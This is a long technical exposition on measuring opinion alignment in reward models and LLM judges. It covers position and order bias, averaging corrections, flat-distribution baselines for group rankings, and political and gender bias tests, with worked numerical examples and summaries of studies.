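Leaving out the list looks like an easy solution, but an option such as "somewhat good" then loses the scale that gives it meaning. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, studied the same choice in language models that grade several documents or responses in one prompt. They split each grade into two parts:

grade in one order = average grade over all orders + deviation for that order

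Grading each candidate alone removes the deviation caused by order, but it can also shift the average score because the prompt no longer includes the other candidates. Including them improved the models' accuracy at identifying passages that answered a question, but made no measurable difference in judging relevance to a search query. With chatbot responses, it helped on some datasets and hurt on another. So if a reward model's opinion distribution differs between prompts that list the response options and prompts that don't, the cause could be a response-order effect or the absence of the response scale in the unlisted prompts.

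### Judges that read two responses together

Some developers replace the reward model with a judge that reads two responses at once and picks the better one. The judge's choice can depend on the order of the responses. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested several such judges by swapping the order of every pair. On one instruction-following benchmark, a judge called RRM-7B chose the better response 75.8% of the time in one order and 29.6% in the other. When the researchers randomized the order, its accuracy was 51.0%, which is close to guessing and would not reveal the bias on its own.

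Across six benchmarks, RRM-7B's accuracy varied by an average of 22.1 points depending on the order of the responses. The average was 4.6 and 6.2 points for two versions of another judge, RM-R1, and 1.3 points for the paper's own judge, which was trained with the order randomised. Scoring each answer separately, as Yang did, avoids this problem, but a list in the prompt can still affect the scores.

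### Moving the right answer through the list

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested position bias in five reward models that score one answer at a time. Three came from Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and one, an older DeBERTa model, from OpenAssistant. Yang's study also used a DeBERTa model from OpenAssistant.

The test used four sets of questions with known answers: school maths (GSM8K-MC), academic subjects (MMLU), factual questions with plausible wrong answers (PlausibleQA) and a mixture of 18 tasks (BigBench). Each prompt listed four options labelled A to D, and each scored response consisted of a letter and the text of that option. The researchers put the correct answer in each position and recorded the model's accuracy for each one. Accuracy should be the same in all four positions if position doesn't matter.

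The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions, in percentage points. The second number in each cell is the result after the researchers applied a correction to the model's internal state.

| Questions | DeBERTa | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 27.7 → 4.3 | 10.8 → 7.9 | 7.6 → 7.7 | 7.8 → 6.4 | 17.2 → 16.0 |
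| MMLU | 15.0 → 7.7 | 5.3 → 4.2 | 0.8 → 0.9 | 2.0 → 2.0 | 1.4 → 1.5 |
| PlausibleQA | 26.7 → 2.7 | 10.8 → 8.0 | 5.9 → 5.9 | 9.2 → 6.8 | 14.3 → 13.5 |
| BigBench | 19.8 → 10.9 | 6.1 → 7.5 | 3.8 → 3.8 | 2.4 → 2.2 | 6.1 → 6.9 |

Fein and colleagues summarise the uncorrected standard deviations as 2% to 28%, although two of the MMLU figures are below 2. With four positions, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions is about 1.7 to 2.8 times the standard deviation. DeBERTa's accuracy in school maths must therefore have changed by at least about 48 points, while Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on MMLU changed by less than 3.

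DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option, while the four newer models favoured the first option over the last. If the options on an opinion scale were always listed in the same order, these biases would pull DeBERTa towards one end of the scale and the newer models towards the other.

Moving an answer in this test also changed the letter in the response, so a model that gave higher scores to the letter "A" would appear to favour the first position. This is a realistic concern, since *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found that language models' preferences for option labels mattered more than position. Fein and colleagues therefore ran a free-form version without letters. The prompt ended with a sentence listing the four possible answers, separated by commas, and the response was just the text of one option.

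The order of the options still affected accuracy. DeBERTa's accuracy differed by 13 to 37 points between the first and last positions, depending on the dataset. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, had a gap of 24.3 points on school maths but only 1.8 on MMLU and none on BigBench. The 24.3-point gap means the top-scored answer changed on at least 24.3% of the maths questions. Neither a high leaderboard rank nor a good result on one dataset therefore guarantees stability.

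### What the correction removed

Fein and colleagues assumed that a reward model represents an answer's position as a direction in its internal state, which is a long list of numbers. For each position, they averaged the states for answers in that position, subtracted the average for answers elsewhere, and scaled the result to length one. They then removed this direction from the state before the final layer turned it into a score:

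corrected state = state − (component of the state along the direction) × direction

With four positions they removed several directions, after adjusting them so that they did not overlap.

In the multiple-choice test, the correction significantly reduced the bias on all four datasets for DeBERTa, on three for AllenAI-Llama-8B and on two for Skywork-Qwen-8B. It had no significant effect on the other two models. In the free-form test, it significantly reduced 10 of the 20 gaps and increased two. It works best when a model has a strong, general preference for one end of the list, as DeBERTa does.

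The correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, but it changed the size of the rewards. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the average lead of the better response fell from 10.68 to 6.94 points, while accuracy stayed almost the same. Smaller leads would matter little for picking the best response, but they flatten an opinion distribution, so applying this correction to a poll could change the alignment scores even for items with no position bias.

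### Would opinion items be more sensitive?

Fein and colleagues note that they mostly studied tasks with verifiable answers. As with paraphrase, reordering may change the top-scoring option more easily on opinion items if the options' scores are closer together, because a small bonus for position could then be enough.

Studies of language models acting as judges support this argument. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is strongest when two responses are similar in quality. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science and Society* (2025) found the same pattern when a language model compared research papers, but the relation was weak. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference answer on 60% to 69% of pairs where order did not change the verdict. On pairs where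 it did, agreement was close to chance, at 47% to 51%.

Tests have also found order effects in decision models, which read a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option without writing any text. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) trained one and measured how far its accuracy fell when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right in every order tested. On MMLU, accuracy fell 9.1 points from an average of 62.4%. On ARC, an easier science test, it fell 4.9 points from an average of 85.0%.

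Opinion items could also be less sensitive than the maths questions. The wording of one option could raise its score enough to keep it highest in every order. Most Pew items have only four or five options, and Liu and colleagues found that order matters more as lists get longer. OpenAI's Decisions API lost 2.2% of its accuracy with four options and 55.8% with 151.

The evidence from actual survey questions comes from a language model that generates answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the response scales given to a small Phi-3 model and found that it favoured later options, whichever of the tested demographic groups it answered as. The researchers suspected that the model's small size contributed to the effect. No published study appears to have tested a reward model by reordering the options across a whole opinion survey.

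### Judges choosing from a rating scale

A rubric, which lists grades and describes each one, is the closest thing to a survey scale in the tests of judges. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to grade texts from 1 to 5. They presented the grades in ten orders, with every grade appearing twice in each position, so a judge without position bias should choose each position 20% of the time.

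| Judge, grading summaries | Chose the first position | Chose the last position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The prompts were the same, so the direction of the bias depends on the model. People tend to favor early options in printed lists, and newer reward models favor the first option. A correction that assumes either pattern would make Gemma-3-27B more biased. Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference, but giving them worked examples from both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

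Xu and colleagues then compared the average grade over the ten balanced orders with the average from repeating one fixed order ten times. Balancing the order significantly improved agreement with human graders in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mainly for the more biased judges. The other four showed no clear difference. Ten random orders did about as well as ten balanced ones, and three balanced orders produced 70% of the improvement that ten did.

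A judge with almost no position bias on average can still change individual decisions when responses are reordered. When the researchers ranked four responses to the same prompt, switching from the fixed order to the balanced average changed GPT-OSS-120B's top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts. Ties may account for some of this, because a single order gives whole-number grades and several responses can share the highest one. In a poll, a model could therefore choose every position equally often overall and still change its answers to individual items when the options are reordered.

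### How averaging over orders works

The simplest account of position bias is that a score has two parts that add up:

reward score = content score + position bonus

Suppose four options have content scores of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and the option listed first gets a bonus of 0.4. The researcher can rotate the list, moving the first option to the end each time, until every option has been first once.

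| Order of the list | Option one | Option two | Option three | Option four | Top option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | One |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Two |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | Three |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Two |
| Average of the four rotations | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Two |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 (reversed) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Two |

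In the original order, option one wins because of its position. When the list is reversed, option two scores highest. Averaging over the rotations gives every option a quarter of the bonus, so each average is 0.1 above the content score, and the ranking and softmax shares are correct. The bonus here is modest. Xu and colleagues fitted a similar additive model to their judges, and the least biased judge's bonuses had a spread close to the one in this example (0.4 and three zeros).

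Reversing the order alone is a less reliable correction. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* used the original order for half the samples and the reversed order for the other half, which keeps neighbouring points on the scale together. In the example, averaging these two orders gives 1.2 for options one and two, 0.9 for option three and 0.7 for option four. Options one and two now tie because each end option comes first in one of the orders, while the middle options never do. A poll corrected by reversal could therefore still exaggerate support for the extremes.

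### When averaging gives the wrong ranking

Averaging recovers the content scores only if the position bonus is the same for every option. Suppose option one gains 1.6 when it comes first, while the others still gain 0.4. Its average over the rotations is 1.4, above option two's 1.3, although option two has the higher content score. Averaging over all 24 possible orders gives the same result, because option one still comes first a quarter of the time. Subtracting a standard 0.4 from whichever option is first changes the averages to 1.3 and 1.2, so option one still ranks higher.

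Effects between neighbouring options cause a different problem, because rotation moves every option through every position but mostly keeps the same neighbours. Suppose the original content scores apply, with no bonus for coming first, but option two loses 0.4 whenever it directly follows option one. This happens in three of the four rotations, so option two averages 0.9, below option one's 1.0. It happens in only 6 of the 24 possible orders, so using all of them raises option two's average to 1.1 and it ranks first again.

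Liu and colleagues found signs of both problems. Applying one correction per position to all questions did not reduce their model's average accuracy loss of 10.4 points, and one method increased it to 12.5. They concluded that most of the order effect was specific to each question. Their training data had put the correct answer in every position equally often, which probably removed much of the general position preference that such a correction could fix. Reward models without that training may have a stronger general preference, as DeBERTa does.

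Averaging over two, four and eight random orders reduced the loss to 7.0, 5.0 and 3.5 points. On a test with ten options, the loss was 8.7 points with a full set of ten rotations and 7.8 with eight random orders. Liu and colleagues suggest that rotation preserves some bias because it keeps the options in the same relative order.

In Frohmann and colleagues' tests, averaging scores across response orders still left a lot of instability in which two responses became the preferred and rejected pair for training. With an ordinary language model as the scorer, two random orders produced different pairs 88% of the time. Two averages of ten orders each still produced different pairs 64% of the time.

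Scoring a four-option item in all 24 orders takes 96 scores and gives an average that doesn't depend on which orders the researcher sampled. But if the options form a scale, 22 of those orders scramble it, for example by listing "definitely not happen" between "definitely happen" and "probably happen". Most of the average then comes from prompts that no pollster would write, which matters if the reward model uses the scale to interpret the options.

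## Can group rankings agree without any opinion behind them?

The best evidence that reward models favour certain people's views is that different models produce similar rankings of human groups. In Yang's study, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67. But Yang compared all seven models with the same people, and a group's alignment score depends on its own answers as well as the model's. If some groups are easier to match than others, the rankings could be similar even if the models favoured nobody's opinions.

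### How a model without preferences ranks people

Suppose a reward model gives the same score to all four answers about robots and jobs. The softmax then produces a flat distribution, with 0.25 for each answer. The table compares this model and two completely certain models with two invented groups. The mixed group, as in earlier examples, splits 0.10, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.15 from "definitely happen" to "definitely not happen". The sceptical group splits 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50 in the same order.

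| Model | Score against the mixed group | Score against the sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.917 | 0.750 |
| Certain of "probably happen" | 0.750 | 0.550 |
| Certain of "definitely not happen" | 0.517 | 0.750 |

The flat model's running totals are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. They differ from the mixed group's by 0.15, 0 and 0.10, so the score is 1 − 0.25/3 = 0.917. A model that puts all its probability on the mixed group's most common answer scores only 0.750.

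All flat models have the same distribution, so they all rank the mixed group above the sceptical one. Over a whole survey, their rankings of the groups would have a correlation of exactly 1. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, reports two other measures alongside the Wasserstein score, but flat models would still agree under any distance measure because their rankings depend only on the groups.

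A model can also have a preference and still rank the groups as a flat model would. For example, it might give "definitely not happen", the sceptical group's most common answer, a higher reward than the other three answers, which all get the same reward.

| Lead of "definitely not happen" | Its share | Score against the mixed group | Score against the sceptical group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.25 | 0.917 | 0.750 |
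| 0.5 points | 0.35 | 0.870 | 0.820 |
| 1 point | 0.48 | 0.817 | 0.900 |

The model and the sceptical group have the same top answer, but when the model's top answer leads by half a point, the model still scores higher against the mixed group. If that lead doubles to one point, the model scores higher against the sceptical group.

The scale of the rewards also affects the score. In the earlier example, shrinking the rewards of 1, 2, 1 and 0 towards zero would raise the score against the mixed group from 0.865 towards 0.917, so the model would look better aligned as its preferences disappeared.

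On an ordered scale, groups score higher against a flat model when their answers balance around the middle. A group split evenly between "probably happen" and "probably not happen" scores 0.833, and so does one split evenly between the two "definitely" answers. A group that is also split evenly, but between "definitely happen" and "probably happen", scores only 0.667.

### Language models and the census

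*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) found this pattern in language models. The researchers gave 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey about facts such as sex, health insurance and income. They read the probability of each answer's letter, as Santurkar and colleagues had done, and compared the results with census data on about 3.2 million people.

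They measured how evenly each distribution was spread with normalised entropy:

normalised entropy = −sum of (share × log share) / log(number of options)

This entropy measure equals 1 when every option has the same share and 0 when one option has the entire share. The entropy of people's answers varies widely between questions. People split almost evenly on sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. Each language model's entropy was similar across questions, and larger models generally had higher entropy.

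Much of the difference between models came from a preference for the answer labelled A, which is normally the first option. All the models had this bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. GPT-2 could appear to represent a mostly female or a mostly male population, depending on the order of the answers to the question about sex. In a further test on smaller models, the letter generally mattered more than the position. When the researchers relabelled option B as "I", small models favoured "I" instead, perhaps because it starts many English sentences.

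The researchers then averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. Models without instruction training had a normalised entropy close to 1 on every question, whatever their size. Entropy varied more for instruction-trained models, but their answers were still generally more even than the census answers. Every model was closer to a flat distribution than to the US population or that of any state. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but was nearer to the census than to a flat distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

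Averaging probabilities could cause part of this flatness. Suppose a model's content preference alone would give one of two answers a share of 0.73, but the model has a much stronger preference for whichever answer is labelled A. That answer might then get 0.99 when it is labelled A and 0.05 when it is labelled B. The average is 0.52, which hides most of the content preference. With a reward model, researchers can avoid this problem by averaging the rewards before applying the softmax, if being in a given position adds the same amount to every option's reward.

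The main result for alignment scores is that models appeared to represent a human group better the more evenly the group's answers were spread. This held before and after the averaging, although averaging greatly changed the order of the models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same trend in two international collections of surveys and in the Pew surveys behind OpinionQA, where they used Santurkar and colleagues' alignment score.

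Santurkar and colleagues reported that models without instruction training were most aligned with lower-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. In the Pew data, these groups' answers are spread more evenly across the options than those of other groups in the same categories. People aged 65 or over and widowed people, whom the models represented poorly, have the least evenly spread answers in their categories. Three large chat models were exceptions before the averaging but not after it.

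### What later studies add

Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, found a similar problem when they told ten language models to answer a values survey as an average person from each of 20 countries. The answers stayed near the middle of most scales whatever the country. The models looked best aligned with India, but largely because India's values are close to the global average.

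To correct for this, they divided each country's distance from the global average by the models' distance from the country. A model that always gave the global average would get a ratio of 1 for every country. The United States had the highest ratio at 1.99, India had 1.02, and 15 of the 20 countries were below 1.

Other studies show that language models are not all flat. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) asked 45 models to predict how people had answered questions from 20 datasets. Their score compares each prediction with a flat one:

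score = 100 × (1 − distance from model to people / distance from flat distribution to people)

A flat distribution scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 100. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, while ten models scored below 0. Instruction-trained models did better than models without that training on questions where people mostly agreed, and worse where people were most divided. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) also found that GPT-3.5 Turbo matched fewer groups as human answers became more varied. A model that gave flat distributions would match more groups as answers became more varied.

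These results come from different tasks, which may explain some of their disagreement. Hu and colleagues asked instruction-trained models to state percentages in words. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) found that a model can sometimes describe a group's answers well even when its probabilities for the answer letters do not match them. A model that gives every answer letter a similar probability may therefore still have information about the group.

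An average can also hide how a model answers individual questions. A score near the political centre may come from moderate answers or from strong answers in opposite directions that cancel out. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) examined eight models item by item and concluded that a near-centre score in a small model reflected a weak response to the content, not centrist views. The larger models leaned consistently towards the libertarian left across items.

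The newest evidence weakens the case for a purely statistical explanation. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. The models' alignment rankings generally agreed in placing richer and more educated people higher, whereas Yang's study had placed people with low incomes near the top. The paper also scored an imaginary model that always chose the middle of the scale, and concluded that differences in how extreme people's answers were did not explain its main findings.

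Even so, midpoint answers may have raised some of the scores, because they are never more than half the scale away from anyone's answer and so avoid the largest penalties. According to the main text, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tended to choose the midpoint. These two models had the highest overall alignment scores, at 0.745 and 0.708, while the lowest score was 0.581.

### Could this explain the reward model rankings?

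The flat-distribution explanation may apply to Yang's results, but no published study appears to have tested it on reward models. Yang did not put the models on a common scale, so a model whose rewards differed little between poll answers would have a nearly flat opinion distribution.

Nearly flat answer distributions from the models would explain why the order of the groups was more consistent than the size of the scores. They would also explain why people with low incomes ranked high, and perhaps why very liberal and very conservative people both ranked low. People with strong political views probably choose answers towards one end of the scale more often, so their answers are further from a flat distribution whichever end they favor.

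Hindus and Buddhists may have come last partly because few of them take part in American polls. Suppose a large population is split evenly on a yes-or-no question. In a random sample of 25 people, the share answering yes will typically be about 8 points away from 50%, so a flat model would score about 0.92. With 1,000 people, the typical error is 1.3 points and the score would be about 0.99. Sampling error also tends to lower small groups' scores with models that aren't flat, so it could make those models' rankings agree too.

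Flatness cannot be the whole explanation. Seven perfectly flat models would agree on every pair of groups, but Yang's models split five to two on whether citizens or non-citizens were better aligned. Some reward models also have widely spaced scores. Skywork-Qwen-8B's average lead in benchmark pairs is more than 10 points, which the softmax would turn into near certainty. Leads between poll answers may be smaller, but they are not necessarily zero. Flatness also would not explain the differences that Christian and colleagues found between Llama-based and Gemma-based models.

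Models with strong preferences can still agree on groups for reasons unrelated to opinion. Yang assumed that if reward models had independent preferences, every group would get a similar average rank. To see why this may not hold, imagine models that each pick one of the four answers at random and give it all the weight. The score for one item is then

1 − average distance between the model's answer and people's answers / 3

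A random answer is on average 1.5 steps from either end of the scale, but only 1 step from either of the two middle answers. In the mixed group, 75% chose a middle answer, so the expected score is 1 − 1.125/3 = 0.625. In the sceptical group, 45% did, so the expected score is 0.575. Over many such items, these random models would all tend to rank the mixed group higher, even though their answers are unrelated to each other and to the questions.

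The Friedman test that Yang used on the groups does not show whether opinions underlie the rankings, because models that choose their answers at random can still rank the groups in a consistent order.

### Three baselines

A better test would compare the observed rankings with those of models that cannot have opinions. Researchers could start by ranking the 60 groups against a flat distribution. If that ranking resembles each reward model's, they can calculate how much agreement remains between two reward models after accounting for it:

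remaining correlation = (r − a × b) / √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

where r is the correlation between the two models' rankings, and a and b are their correlations with the flat ranking. Suppose r is 0.67. If a and b are both 0.8, the remaining correlation is only 0.08, so closeness to flat accounts for nearly all the agreement. If they are both 0.4, it is 0.61. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, used the same kind of calculation to check whether a language model's internal map of human groups merely reflected similarities between the groups' names.

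The flat baseline also helps interpret the size of a score. If we apply Hu and colleagues' formula to the Wasserstein distance, the example with rewards of 1, 2, 1 and 0 scores 100 × (1 − 0.405/0.25) = −62 against the mixed group. An alignment score of 0.865 can therefore be worse than having no preference. When a group's answers are almost flat, the denominator is close to zero and the result becomes erratic, so Hu and colleagues divided by an average over the whole dataset.

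A second baseline would shuffle each model's rewards independently among the options of every item. This keeps the size and spread of the rewards but breaks their connection with the answers. Researchers could repeat the shuffle a thousand times and record the average correlation between the models' group rankings each time. If the observed correlation of 0.67 fell within the usual range, shared opinions would not be needed to explain it. If it fell above that range, it would show that the models agree about particular answers, though the cause could still be a shared tendency to reward certain words or positions among the options. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) used a related baseline for simulated survey answers, made by shuffling the human responses.

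Finally, researchers could multiply all of a model's rewards by the same number, such as 0.5 or 2, and rank the groups again. They could also rescale the models so that their opinion distributions have the same average entropy. If the order of the groups changes, the ranking depends on the scale of the rewards, which doesn't affect which answers the model scores higher. All three baselines use rewards and poll results that a study like Yang's has already collected, so researchers wouldn't need to rerun any reward model.

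## If a result is stable, is it an opinion?

Suppose a reward model gave the same opinion distribution under every wording and order, and its ranking of human groups clearly differed from a flat model's. Its scores would then depend on what the answers say. There would still be at least three ways to interpret what kind of property the scores reflect.

### Three interpretations

The most ambitious interpretation of a stable result is that the reward model has a general leaning, such as a preference for secular or left-wing views, and that each survey item samples it. Pollsters make a similar assumption about people when they combine several questions into one scale. A single leaning explains the contrast over relationship words that Christian and colleagues found across 54 prompts more simply than 54 separate leanings, and it should also show up on new questions about the same subject.

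A more sceptical interpretation is that a reward model has only separate reactions to particular texts. It is trained to predict which of two replies people chose, and that task doesn't require its scores on abortion to be related to its scores on taxes. Averages would still be stable, because the same 493 unrelated reactions produce the same alignment score each time. This interpretation fits the preferences for particular words and the effects of prompt templates described earlier, which don't belong to any recognisable outlook.

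Researchers could also drop the word "opinion". If a reward model consistently gives some views higher scores, training should push a language model towards them, whether the scores reflect a general leaning or many separate accidents. A developer who wants to know what a chatbot will say about immigration doesn't have to settle whether the reward model believes anything. But this approach depends on the empirical claim that scores for survey answers predict the effects of training.

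If a reward model has a general leaning, different ways of measuring it should agree. The practical interpretation allows them to disagree, as long as at least one predicts behaviour.

### Left-leaning or Southern?

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) measured political leanings with paired statements instead of a poll. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. One statement might call for more regulation of business and the other for less. All three existing reward models they tested scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The gap was wider in the larger models, although these also had different training data.

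The researchers then trained their own reward models on true and false statements instead of human preferences, after removing the small amount of political content they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations of four datasets and three model sizes, the left-leaning statements still scored higher on average. A simple model that used only sequences of up to three words showed a similar pattern on one dataset but not on the others, so superficial style probably explains only part of the result. The cause is unknown, but a reward model can evidently develop a political leaning without being trained on annotators' political preferences.

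The size of the leaning varied by topic. The table combines the overall effect in Fulay and colleagues' regression with the adjustment for each topic. Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns are on different scales.

| Topic | Existing reward models | Reward models trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.371 | −0.066 |
| Labour unions | −0.669 | −0.232 |
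| Death penalty | −0.483 | 0.151 |
| Taxation | 0.125 | 0.031 |

The existing models strongly favoured the left on climate change and slightly favoured the right on taxation, though the small taxation figure may be due to chance. A general leaning can allow for some variation, since few people take the standard party line on everything. But we could not predict much about a reward model's scores on taxes from knowing that it leans left on average.

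Yang's poll-based study seems to contradict this, because its reward models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education. However, the two studies share only one model, UltraRM-13B. They also used different versions of OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model.

The two methods also measure different things. Fulay and colleagues asked which of two statements the reward model scored higher, whereas Yang asked which group's distribution of answers was closest to the model's.

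| Group | Share choosing the left-wing answer | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moderate | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Very conservative | 0.35 | 0.75 |

In the example, the model prefers the left-wing answer but matches very conservative people better than very liberal ones, because its preference is mild and the very liberal people are almost unanimous. Many Pew items, such as the one about robots and jobs, have no obvious left-wing answer.

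The results are therefore compatible but don't confirm each other, because either a left-leaning model or a nearly flat one could produce Yang's ranking.

The one model in both studies gives a further reason for caution. UltraRM was the largest of the three existing models that Fulay and colleagues tested, and it had the largest left-leaning gap. In Yang's StereoSet test, it preferred stereotyped continuations for every demographic group. Anyone who took the first result as a sign of a broadly progressive outlook would have expected the opposite. (A stereotyped sentence may simply look like a more likely continuation, so the second result is not good evidence of a conservative outlook.)

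### Two tests of gender bias

Tests meant to measure the same bias can also give different results. In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's study, ArmoRM-8B looked almost perfectly neutral on the WinoGender pronoun test, scoring the female version higher in about 51% of pairs. But on StereoSet, it scored the stereotyped continuation higher in about 67% of gender pairs, the strongest such preference among the five models studied closely.

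The same thing happened in a wider group of 16 reward models. On StereoSet, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the reverse. On WinoGender, six favoured the male version, four favoured the female version and six showed no clear preference. Three of those last six preferred stereotypes on StereoSet. Ghazaryan and Dönmez ranked the models by the size of their bias on each test, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.38, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models.

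Part of the explanation is that "gender bias" can mean preferring one pronoun overall or following occupational stereotypes. Suppose a model scored "he" higher for engineers and "she" higher for nurses. Over a balanced set of occupations it would favour each pronoun about half the time, so it would look neutral in the overall WinoGender comparison even though it followed the stereotype in every case. A model that always preferred "he" would look heavily biased on WinoGender, but it might have no particular tendency to follow stereotypes.

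Reward models that avoided one kind of stereotype didn't necessarily avoid others. Across 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores were more likely to avoid stereotypes about race (correlation 0.56) and religion (0.52), but not gender (−0.37, not statistically significant). If reward models had a general aversion to stereotypes, we would expect avoidance of all three kinds to rise together.

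All this counts against a single broad leaning, but it is compatible with several narrower ones, such as a preference for male pronouns or an aversion to racial stereotypes. Each of these could be stable and matter in training.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

Agreement between tests is not enough if none of them predicts what a model does. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 language models three questionnaires that psychologists developed for people. They compared the scores on each questionnaire with the models' behaviour on a practical task about the same subject.

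| Questionnaire | Practical task | What the researchers looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Writing reference letters for men and women | Differences in the use of gender-stereotyped words |
| Racism | Recommending neighbourhoods to white and Black users | Differences in how well off the neighbourhoods were |
| Moral values | Giving advice on real-life dilemmas | Whether the advice supported each value |

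Rephrasing the questions affected most models no more than it affected 150 Americans who took the same tests. Reversing the answer options had a larger effect. After the reversal, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism questions.

The scores were also related to one another in the way that research on people would predict. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47, and models that put more weight on fairness had somewhat lower scores for hostile sexism. (With 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.)

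But the questionnaire scores failed to predict behaviour. The correlations were weakly positive at best, and negative for sexism and racism. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet its reference letters for women contained many words about warmth and kindness, which can count against a candidate for a senior job. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but show greater racial differences in their housing recommendations.

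Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women or Black people can trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. Similarly, training a reward model against offensive content could teach it to give a crude survey answer a low score without teaching it to detect subtle bias in a letter.

The study used only one practical task per subject, and a different task might have matched the models' answers better. It also tested language models, not reward models. Still, it shows that a model's answers can stay the same when questions are reworded, and be consistent with one another, without predicting how the model will behave.

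### Views and style in full replies

Survey options are short, but chatbots usually write paragraphs. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested views expressed in full replies. The researchers started with statements from the World Values Survey and had GPT-4o write two opposing replies to a related user question. They then had each reply rewritten in 16 styles, which varied in length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. They tested two reward models, both from Skywork, and four language models that chose the better of two replies.

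When the models had no information about the user, they generally favoured secular replies that gave less importance to God, national pride and respect for authority, but they differed on abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people. This is the best evidence here for a general leaning, because the pattern appears in full replies and points in roughly the same direction as Fulay and colleagues' results. In both studies, however, an OpenAI model wrote the texts for both sides. If such models write secular or left-leaning arguments more fluently, both tests would show the same leaning for a reason unrelated to the views themselves.

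The main experiment gave each model a user profile with roughly 200 statements about the user's values and four about preferred style, and asked which reply the user would like better. The best model was right about 75% of the time. With only the relevant parts of the profile, accuracy rose above 99%, although Ghate and colleagues had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged without error in that condition.

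In some pairs, one reply expressed the user's values in the wrong style and the other expressed the opposite values in the right style. On average, the models preferred the reply in the right style about two-thirds of the time, and the Skywork reward model built on Qwen did so about 73% of the time. The longer list of values in the profile does not explain this, because the models still favoured style when the profile had four statements of each kind.

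This matters for opinion polls because the options of a survey item are usually similar in style. "Probably happen" and "probably not happen" differ by one word, so a small preference for one view can decide which scores higher. In a full reply, a difference in length or tone could easily outweigh that preference. The experiment doesn't prove this happens, since it tested whether models follow a user's stated preferences, not how strongly their own scores depend on views. But most of the models also favoured longer replies when they had no profile to follow.

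### Do poll answers predict the trained model?

To support the practical interpretation, someone would have to poll a reward model, train a language model on it, and show that the trained model's opinions shift as predicted from the poll. None of these studies did that. Yang lists training language models as future work. Fulay and colleagues suggest that reward models may explain part of the left-wing leaning others have found in chatbots, but did not train a chatbot to test this. Ghazaryan and Dönmez say they did not test the effects on trained models.

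The formula given earlier for reinforcement learning shows what such a test should look for. For two replies that express opposite views,

odds after training = odds before training × exp(β × lead in reward)

Suppose a language model expresses view A 20% of the time and view B 80% of the time, so the odds of A are 0.25. If the reward model scores A half a point higher than B and the KL penalty coefficient β is 1, training raises the odds to 0.25 × 1.65 = 0.41, and the model expresses A 29% of the time. The reward model favours A, but the trained model still usually expresses B. A poll of the reward model should therefore predict the direction and size of the change in opinions during training, but not the trained model's final opinions.

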